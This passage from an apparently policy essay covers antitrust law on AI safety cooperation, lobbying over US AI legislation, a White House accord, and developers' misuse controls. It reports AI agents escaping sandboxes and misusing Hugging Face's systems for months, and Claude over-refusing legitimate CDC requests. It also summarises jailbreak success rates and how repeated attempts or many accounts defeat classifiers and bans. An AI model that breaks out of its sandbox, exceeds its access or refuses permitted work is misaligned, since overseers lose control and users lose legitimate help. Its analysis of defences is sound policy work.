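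None of these deals is known to let one company inspect or limit another's AI work, as a safety deal would. The UK's competition regulator cleared Google's investment in Anthropic in 2024 because it found Google had not gained material influence over the company. A safety deal would be meant to give the leader influence, so regulators would examine it much more closely.

### What the law forbids

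In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, or restrict output when that is the agreement's only point. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies that break the law can face criminal charges, and private parties can sue them for three times their losses.

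A separate law, the Clayton Act, prohibits mergers and share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must notify the government of large deals and wait for permission before completing them.

The European Union has similar rules. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and doesn't eliminate competition. The last condition would be especially hard for an agreement among all the leading AI developers to meet. The EU also blocks mergers that would significantly impede effective competition.

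Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how these rules, mainly in EU law, might apply to AI in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They considered many proposals for cooperation, including OpenAI's promise to assist a rival and the Windfall Clause. They found tensions with competition law, but thought companies could avoid many of them by designing the agreements carefully. The four cases below differ mainly in how much independence each company gives up.

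### Sharing safety findings

Sharing safety findings is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US competition law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. A developer that tells its rivals how agents escaped from a sandbox is sharing much the same kind of information.

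The companies have to be careful about what else they reveal, because sharing prices, customers or release dates would let them coordinate their business plans. A warning about a new capability is harder to classify, because rivals may also learn from it what a company is about to sell. A neutral body would reduce this risk if it received such warnings first and removed the commercial details before passing them on.

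Shared standards can also keep competitors out. In *The "Safety" Cartel*, aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Letting smaller developers help write the standards would weaken this objection.

### Agreeing to pause

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work whenever a model fails. That developer would notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after studying the danger and adding adequate safeguards.

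Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange a pause, with very different legal risks. Each company could pause voluntarily under public pressure, the companies could sign an agreement, they could all hire the same auditor and pause when it told them to, or a government could require them to pause. A company that decides on its own to pause, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, has made no agreement with its rivals, and companies that pause because a law requires it are obeying the law. An agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk, and hiring the same auditor wouldn't remove that risk if they had all agreed to obey the auditor.

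The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a court could see an agreed slowdown as a restriction of output. If the court decided that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, the agreement would probably be illegal per se, however good the safety argument. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of professional engineers, which defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is bad.

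David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He also thinks the law protects such an agreement as an ancillary restraint, meaning a restriction that is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project.

This argument works much better for some pauses than for others. Suppose several companies are jointly developing a way to contain hacking agents, and agree not to train more capable ones until it passes a test. Their pause has a clear purpose and end. A general promise to improve AI more slowly has neither, and looks much more like a cartel. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks AI companies have weakened their position by talking about slowing down, when they could have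 talked about developing safety procedures together and treated any delay as a side effect.

### Buying a rival

US agencies often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presumed that a deal was illegal if it raised this total by more than 100 points and left it above 1,800.

Suppose five AI developers have 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the market. The sum of their squared shares is 2,450. If the leader buys one of the smallest, the sum rises by 2 × 35 × 10, or 700 points, to 3,150. The leader could not buy any company with more than about 1.4% of the market without triggering the presumption against the merger. It could try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by arguing that the market changes too quickly for shares to mean much. The usual exception for a failing company would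 not cover a reckless rival that was doing well.

Time is an even bigger problem. The first waiting period for a US merger is usually 30 days, which is longer than the lead that CA23 expects, and investigating a difficult deal can take a year.

### Trading profit for control

Karnofsky's idea of giving a rival a share of the profits in return for control could easily be legally riskier than a merger, even though both companies would survive. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a deal between two companies that had both taught courses for the Georgia bar exam. One left the Georgia market, and the other paid it a fee for each student and a share of revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court found the agreement unlawful on its face.

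A developer that pays a rival not to release its AI systems is making a similar bargain, even if it has a better reason. The companies would have a stronger case if an independent body ran a safety test and the rival remained free to sell any system that passed, set its own prices, and compete for the same customers. The Windfall Clause carries less legal risk, because a company can sign it alone and doesn't pay its rivals.

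OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. OpenAI can legally decide on its own to stop competing, but in the charter it promises to work out the details in agreements with the other project. An agreement between two leading developers that one will stop competing could be illegal.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations between companies about safety. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver just to talk about safety. These positions are compatible, since talking about safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

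Officials have shown little enthusiasm for exempting AI developers from competition law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, saying that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

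Companies have had little official guidance on how far they can legally cooperate. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the department has reportedly considered updating its guidance since Amodei's essay. Restoring the old guidelines would not solve the problem, because they offered a safe zone to competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less (Mondaq, *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*), and the leading developers together probably have far more. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, was still asking lawyers whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

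In the meantime, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and say whether it would sue. This would be most useful for a limited plan, such as a common test for sandboxes. A favourable answer would not stop a state or a private company from suing.

### The case for strict enforcement

Companies have used cooperation on safety and pollution as cover for agreements not to compete. Several European carmakers worked together on technology to clean up diesel exhaust, then agreed not to do better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission imposed fines of about €875 million over the agreement. AI developers could similarly use a common safety standard as a reason to do no more than the agreed minimum.

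Competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when one of Anthropic's safety practices attracted recruits, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down about it. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If all the companies agreed on the same practices, they would have less reason to outdo each other, and Amodei's method would stop working.

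A slowdown could also protect the companies that proposed it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that embedded evaluators become an advantage for Anthropic if the government forces its competitors to have them too. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) notes that large companies can easily afford audits that a start-up can't. Consolidation is also politically dangerous because it leaves fewer companies able to resist or expose a leader that abuses its power.

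These are good reasons to refuse a broad exemption, but weaker reasons to leave the law as it is. As Karnofsky warned, a company can satisfy its customers long before its systems are safe enough to rule out a catastrophe, and most of the people at risk are not customers. A legal speed limit, which Amodei proposed in his second essay, would address many of the objections, because public officials would set it and every frontier company would have to obey it. If Congress is too slow, a temporary waiver for a specific pause would be the next best option, provided officials supervised it and any developer could join.

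### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive conduct and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026), not whether the companies are forming a cartel. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes it from a study the agency began in 2024 of how investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in Anthropic and OpenAI affected competition.

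The FTC has since sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials, and plans to question top executives. It had announced no findings when it confirmed the investigation.

The inquiry could still affect safety deals. If a company attracts customers with a safety promise and then breaks it, the FTC may be able to treat the promise as deceptive. This would make public pledges more believable, because breaking them could bring a penalty, but it could also lead companies to promise less. Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" was clear enough for outsiders to see that OpenAI had not met it, and a cautious lawyer would probably have advised him to be vaguer.

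## What have leading developers lobbied for, and has it worked?

A careful leader would lobby for binding rules mainly because a law applies to every developer in the country, including one that thinks the danger is imaginary. An agreement between companies covers only those that sign it, and competition law limits what they can agree to.

In the example with two equal firms, a firm gained 16.5 by being hasty, whatever its rival did. If a regulator catches half of all hasty firms before the race ends and fines them, being careful becomes the better choice once the fine exceeds 33, or a third of the prize. A firm that sees no risk of disaster gains 30 by being hasty, so the fine has to exceed 60. That is a very large fine, but the leader doesn't have to pay for it and the firm doesn't have to agree to it.

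Real penalties are much smaller. SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, caps fines at $1 million per violation. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue for the year.

### What a monitoring regime needs

A monitoring-and-standards regime needs tests, auditors, a way to find large projects, and the power to stop them.

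Karnofsky suggested in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* that companies could start by writing the tests and standards themselves. Each standard would name a dangerous ability and the safety measures a company must take if it finds that ability in a system. For example, a developer whose system could copy itself and survive on the internet might have to stop releasing it and stop training much larger systems until the developer had strong evidence of security and alignment.

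Karnofsky hoped that a few leaders would adopt such standards voluntarily, and that others would follow because refusing would put off recruits and investors. Governments could then copy the rules and hire the people who had made them work. He expected early standards to be vague and easy to game, but thought they would still make it more awkward for a company to scale up a system it couldn't show to be safe.

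A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the government license competing organisations to check developers' work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, explains that the government could revoke the licence of an organisation whose checks turned out to be poor. This would give auditors a reason to be strict, although the government might discover a bad audit only after an accident.

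A regulator also has to know which projects exist. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so chip makers and data centres could report their biggest customers. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented rate), a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer could fall outside the law. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or base it on what systems can do.

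Projects in other countries are harder to find. Karnofsky pointed out that the US already watches for signs of foreign nuclear weapons programmes without asking permission, and could do the same for AI projects that use huge amounts of computing power.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop a dangerous project in time. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but says its priority is to give the government more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why early action matters. OpenAI's agents had already been misusing the company's systems for two months, but an official would have had no obvious reason during that time to call a catastrophe imminent.

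### How much time rules can buy

Even a good regime may only delay the danger. Carl Shulman supposed fourfold growth each year, and at that rate a defector with a sixteenth of the leader's resources would be only about two years behind.

Rules that cut defectors' resources to 1/16 of what they would otherwise be therefore delay them by about two years. A four-year delay would require a cut to 1/256. If AI speeds up research until growth reaches sixteenfold a year, these delays are half as long.

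Shulman contrasted this with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Campaigns against them cut adoption by more than half, but the countries that kept using them did not come to produce all the world's electricity or food within a few years. With AI, a small group that keeps developing it could soon matter as much as everyone else.

He still thought an extra three, six or twelve months would be worth having, because researchers might use them to get alignment working. Rules are therefore most useful to a developer that has a plan for using the extra time.

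### Why Karnofsky hesitated

In February 2023, Karnofsky advised against drawing governments' attention to AI and also suggested that a leading company might lobby for such a regime. Karnofsky (2023) gave his reasons for the advice four days later in *How major governments can help with the most important century*. He argued that governments are "stickier" than companies, meaning that they find it harder to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also worried that they were too attached to what he called the competition frame, in which the important thing is to build powerful AI before other countries do, and that they paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could endanger everyone at once.

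He therefore advised governments to avoid premature action, hire people who understood the risks, and find out how advanced other countries' AI was.

These positions are compatible if timing matters. A company with a clear lead and good evidence of danger is asking for something specific, whereas a company that merely tells politicians AI is important may start a race. By the summer of 2026 the developers had plenty of evidence, which weakened the worry about acting too early but not the worry about competition. When President Trump set up a federal task force on AI that October, he said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World".

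### The states went first

American states have passed the strongest rules so far, and the leading developers have disagreed about them.

| Measure | Main duties | Developers' positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Write a safety plan, be able to shut models down, hire an outside auditor every year | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then gave it cautious approval. Elon Musk backed it | Vetoed |
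| SB 53, California (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, but both wanted a federal law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
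| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | None for developers | Dario Amodei opposed it. OpenAI had asked for federal rules to override state ones | Removed by the Senate, 99 votes to 1 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Publish safety information, report incidents, submit to outside checks | OpenAI backs mandatory audits | Still in the House, under revision |

SB 1047 came closest to the regime Karnofsky described. Anthropic objected to letting California sue a developer before any harm happened, and lawmakers narrowed that power. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

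SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. It doesn't require audits or the ability to shut a model down. The developers' lobbying was only one influence on this, but the provisions they had resisted most were left out.

Audits have since returned to state legislation. Illinois's SB 315 requires them, and in autumn 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors through SB 813 and AB 1405. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) attributes the many new state laws partly to concern about the recent break-ins by AI agents. If that is right, these accidents did more to advance audits than any company's lobbying had.

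A similar effort in Utah failed. A bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. Fiefia plans to try again in 2027.

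### The fight over federal law

A federal law could override, or pre-empt, these state laws. Developers have an understandable reason to want this, since following one set of rules is easier than following fifty. But pre-emption can also remove the state rules without replacing them.

After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban, the White House tried other ways to block state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

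Congress has been slower. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel on 1 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). At the rate Shulman supposed, effective computing power would grow 64-fold in that time.

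Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills and put the main safety rules into the separate FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the Act would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the Act would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

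On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal law a floor instead, so that states could keep any law that protected people more. This would suit a careful developer better, because a weak compromise in Congress could no longer override a stronger law in California, though it would be much less attractive to a developer that mainly wants a single set of rules. Trahan's version would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to help build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

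The industry's economic case for pre-emption is weak. The CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. That may be true of one of his examples, laws about checking users' ages, but laws that cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would affect few small businesses.

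Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in November and will control the agenda from January, though Trump could still veto whatever they pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, and that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety.

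### What the money is for

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, both company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Together with the first-half totals in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, that makes about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI over nine months. Older companies spend much more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year.

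The filings list topics but not what a company asked for. Anthropic listed export controls, children's online safety and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI listed copyright, cyber evaluations and safety oversight. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI also listed antitrust protection for sharing information. OpenAI's chief lobbyist had said the companies didn't need a waiver just to talk about safety, so OpenAI may have wanted protection for something more ambitious than talking, or simply more certainty.

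Opponents of AI regulation have more money behind them than supporters do, and the difference is clearest in elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta set up its own political committees. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation, but this is an overstatement, since Anthropic has used some of its money to support regulation.

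Shortly before the midterms, an opinion piece in Truthout, *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, put combined spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries at over half a billion dollars. It doesn't separate the two, so the AI companies' share is unclear.

The spending hasn't kept AI off the political agenda. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice of candidate, and the incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised investigations. The spending may have been more effective in individual races, or in persuading lawmakers not to propose strict bills, but neither effect is easy to measure.

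### From a call for law to a voluntary accord

Employees also put pressure on the companies. In July 2026, they published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei gave his September essay a similar title.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Six days later, Chris Lehane told lawmakers that the company supported the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) notes that this was the first time OpenAI had backed such a federal requirement. On paper, OpenAI did what Karnofsky had hoped a leading developer would do and asked the government to impose binding rules on it and its rivals alike.

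Trump preferred what he called "tremendous self-policing", as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) recounts. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and for dangers related to biological and chemical weapons.
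2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties and says only that turning its promises into law may make sense "over time". OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in the same month that OpenAI asked for a law. A president who doesn't want to regulate can now cite the accord as a reason to wait, though the companies may reasonably have thought that a weak accord was better than nothing.

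The accord includes some of what a regime needs, namely auditors and a promise to set standards. But it gives nobody the job of finding dangerous projects at companies that haven't signed, and nobody the power to stop one. The signatories also choose their own auditors.

The follow-up has been modest. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team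 and hire its auditor by 31 December. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee will "aim" to have met.

These dates at least give outsiders something to check.

### Do the leaders want rules that burden smaller rivals?

Critics often say that leading AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that only they can afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, also a vice chair of Trump's task force, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to build a regulatory "moat".

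The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep newcomers out. In 1983 Bruce Yandle added that the most durable rules tend to have both sincere and selfish supporters. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. An AI company can support a rule for both reasons at once, so it is more useful to ask whom each rule burdens than to argue about the company's motives.

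The rules in the table cost small companies very little. SB 1047 applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act increases a developer's duties with its size. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have almost no duties. Most of the compliance cost falls on the leading developers themselves, so these laws would be a poor way for them to burden small rivals.

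The charge better fits the voluntary process for reviewing powerful models before release. Trump ordered officials to create it in June 2026, and the largest companies agreed to it at the White House in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the details. Developers can apparently submit a model for up to 30 days, but outsiders don't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access. The process seems to leave out open-weight models. This spares their developers the review, but some fear that customers will prefer a rival's "government-approved" system.

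Smaller developers can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the rules, partly so that Congress could use them to write a law. The companies at the meeting benefit from the secrecy, though they may not have asked for it.

Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. When Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts (2024), the experts mainly worried that industry influence would produce weak rules, or none. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has seen such negotiations from the companies' side, describes in *Import AI 410* (2025) how this can happen without corruption. A government negotiating voluntary commitments faces companies with far more staff and much better information about the technology. If it tries to pass a law instead, the companies will usually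 fight it or, at best, help in ways that tilt the rules in their favor.

The developers' record fits this second kind of capture better than the first. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. A month later, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had privately asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI then opposed California's SB 1047, the first American bill that would have put strong duties on it. A preference for national rules can explain why it opposed the California bill, but not why it lobbied in Europe. OpenAI may well have changed its mind after the break-ins, and its support for mandatory audits is the best evidence of that. Anthropic has been more consistent in public, though it also tried to weaken SB 1047's enforcement.

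Exempting small developers answers the charge of regulatory capture, but it leaves out some projects that may later become dangerous. Shulman's defector has a sixteenth of the leader's resources. If the leader trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, the defector can use about 6 × 10²⁵, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring small developers to run a few cheap tests, and imposing the expensive duties only on those whose systems turn out to be dangerous.

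A company's support for a rule is most convincing when the rule would burden it more than its rivals. Support for mandatory audits is less convincing, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already let evaluators in and would lose little if everyone had to. Support for the legal speed limit that Amodei proposed is more convincing, since the limit would slow the leading company first. Giving officials the power to halt a release would also burden a leader. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked Congress in November to give officials that power, and the FRONTIER Act gives the leading developers an obvious opportunity to ask for it too.

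## How far can a developer control what its systems are used for?

Until laws cover more of what people may do with AI, developers mostly decide what their own systems may be used for. A developer chooses who may open an account, sets rules for customers, and trains its model to refuse some requests. It can also screen questions and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse.

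Karnofsky wanted a careful project to prevent dangerous uses of its systems, but he was unenthusiastic about many of the restrictions companies had in 2023. In his Cold Takes advice to AI companies, he wrote that stopping people from making pornography or misleading images was mostly not a key way to reduce the largest risks. He thought the hype from seeing what a system could do might be more dangerous than the direct harm from such uses.

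He is probably right about everyday content. But developers have since aimed their strongest controls at biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a single success could be catastrophic. These controls deal only with misuse. They would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because no customer asked for it and OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

### Accounts and rules

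The simplest control is to refuse someone an account. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned by businesses based in China or other unsupported regions. OpenAI asks organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can build products on some of its advanced models.

Determined customers can get around these checks. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might need.

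A developer may not know who its users are, because many people reach its models through other companies' products. The US military, for example, used Claude through Anthropic's partners.

Customers who get an account agree to a usage policy. The policy can't block misuse, but honest customers learn from it what is off limits, and the developer has grounds to close the account of anyone who breaks it.

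### Training a model to refuse

Developers train their models to turn down harmful requests. But a vaccine researcher and a terrorist can ask the same question about a virus, and the model usually can't verify who is asking.

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

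People who want a forbidden answer look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks work only on some questions, but a universal jailbreak works on nearly all of them. This makes it far more dangerous, because somebody building a weapon needs many correct answers in a row.

### Screening questions and answers

A classifier is a separate model that screens a conversation and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers built a pair of them. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block, and used it to generate large numbers of artificial examples. They then trained one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model writes it, so that the second can cut the answer off partway. When a new danger appears, the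 developer can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

The researchers tried 10,000 artificial jailbreaks on a version of Claude. When refusal training was the model's only protection, 86% succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced that to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

People are harder to stop than synthetic attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its classifiers in a demonstration with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An earlier version of the classifiers had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by invited testers, but it refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

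Anthropic's next system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), checks each answer together with the question that prompted it, because an answer can look harmless by itself. It also uses probes, which add very little computation. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single large classifier the researchers compared it with. In around 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

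These are Anthropic's own figures, but outside evidence supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them was getting harder. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Seven hours of work will deter a casual user but not a government or a well-organised terrorist group, so a developer can't rely on classifiers alone.

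Classifiers also work better on some subjects than others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with making nerve gas, but security professionals look for software flaws every day, using the same skills as criminals. A classifier for cyberattacks will therefore make more mistakes, and the people it blocks will often be defenders.

### Five hundred thousand false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In 100 million requests, 1,000 are dangerous. The classifier catches 950 of them and misses 50, but it also flags about 500,000 harmless requests. Only about one alarm in 527 is real. At five minutes each, checking all the alarms would take nearly 42,000 hours, or a year of full-time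 work for about 21 people.

Developers usually check for misuse in stages. Anthropic's newer system runs a classifier that needs little compute on everything, then runs a more compute-intensive one on whatever the first flags. OpenAI does something similar for biology, starting with a fast classifier that only detects whether a conversation is about the subject.

Suppose the second classifier in the example has the same error rates as the first, and their mistakes are independent. It passes on about 902 of the 950 real alarms and only 2,500 of the false ones, so more than a quarter of the remaining alarms are real. Reviewing the remaining alarms takes under 300 hours. If the second classifier costs 40 times as much to run as the first, using both this way costs only 1.2 times as much as using the first alone.

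But the system now misses about 98 dangerous requests instead of 50. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Companies can also judge an account by its whole history. A harmless user who sends 20 requests has about a 10% chance of setting off at least one alarm from the first classifier, but only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of setting off three or more. Someone who sends 20 dangerous requests will almost certainly set off at least three. Again, this assumes the errors are independent, and for some people they aren't. A virologist's questions may all look suspicious for the same innocent reason. Companies can check who such customers are and then relax the filters for them.

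Finally, a company can match its response to the strength of the evidence. Wrongly refusing one answer is a nuisance, but wrongly closing an account can stop somebody's work, and wrongly reporting a person to the police can do far more harm. A single alarm might justify blocking an answer, but the harsher steps should wait until a person has reviewed the account.

### Bans, and what monitoring has found

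Closing accounts matters because an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 14 independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one past it. If the company bans an account after three alarms, the chance falls to about 14% per account. But an attacker with ten accounts has about a 79% chance, so bans work only as well as the checks that stop one person from opening many accounts.

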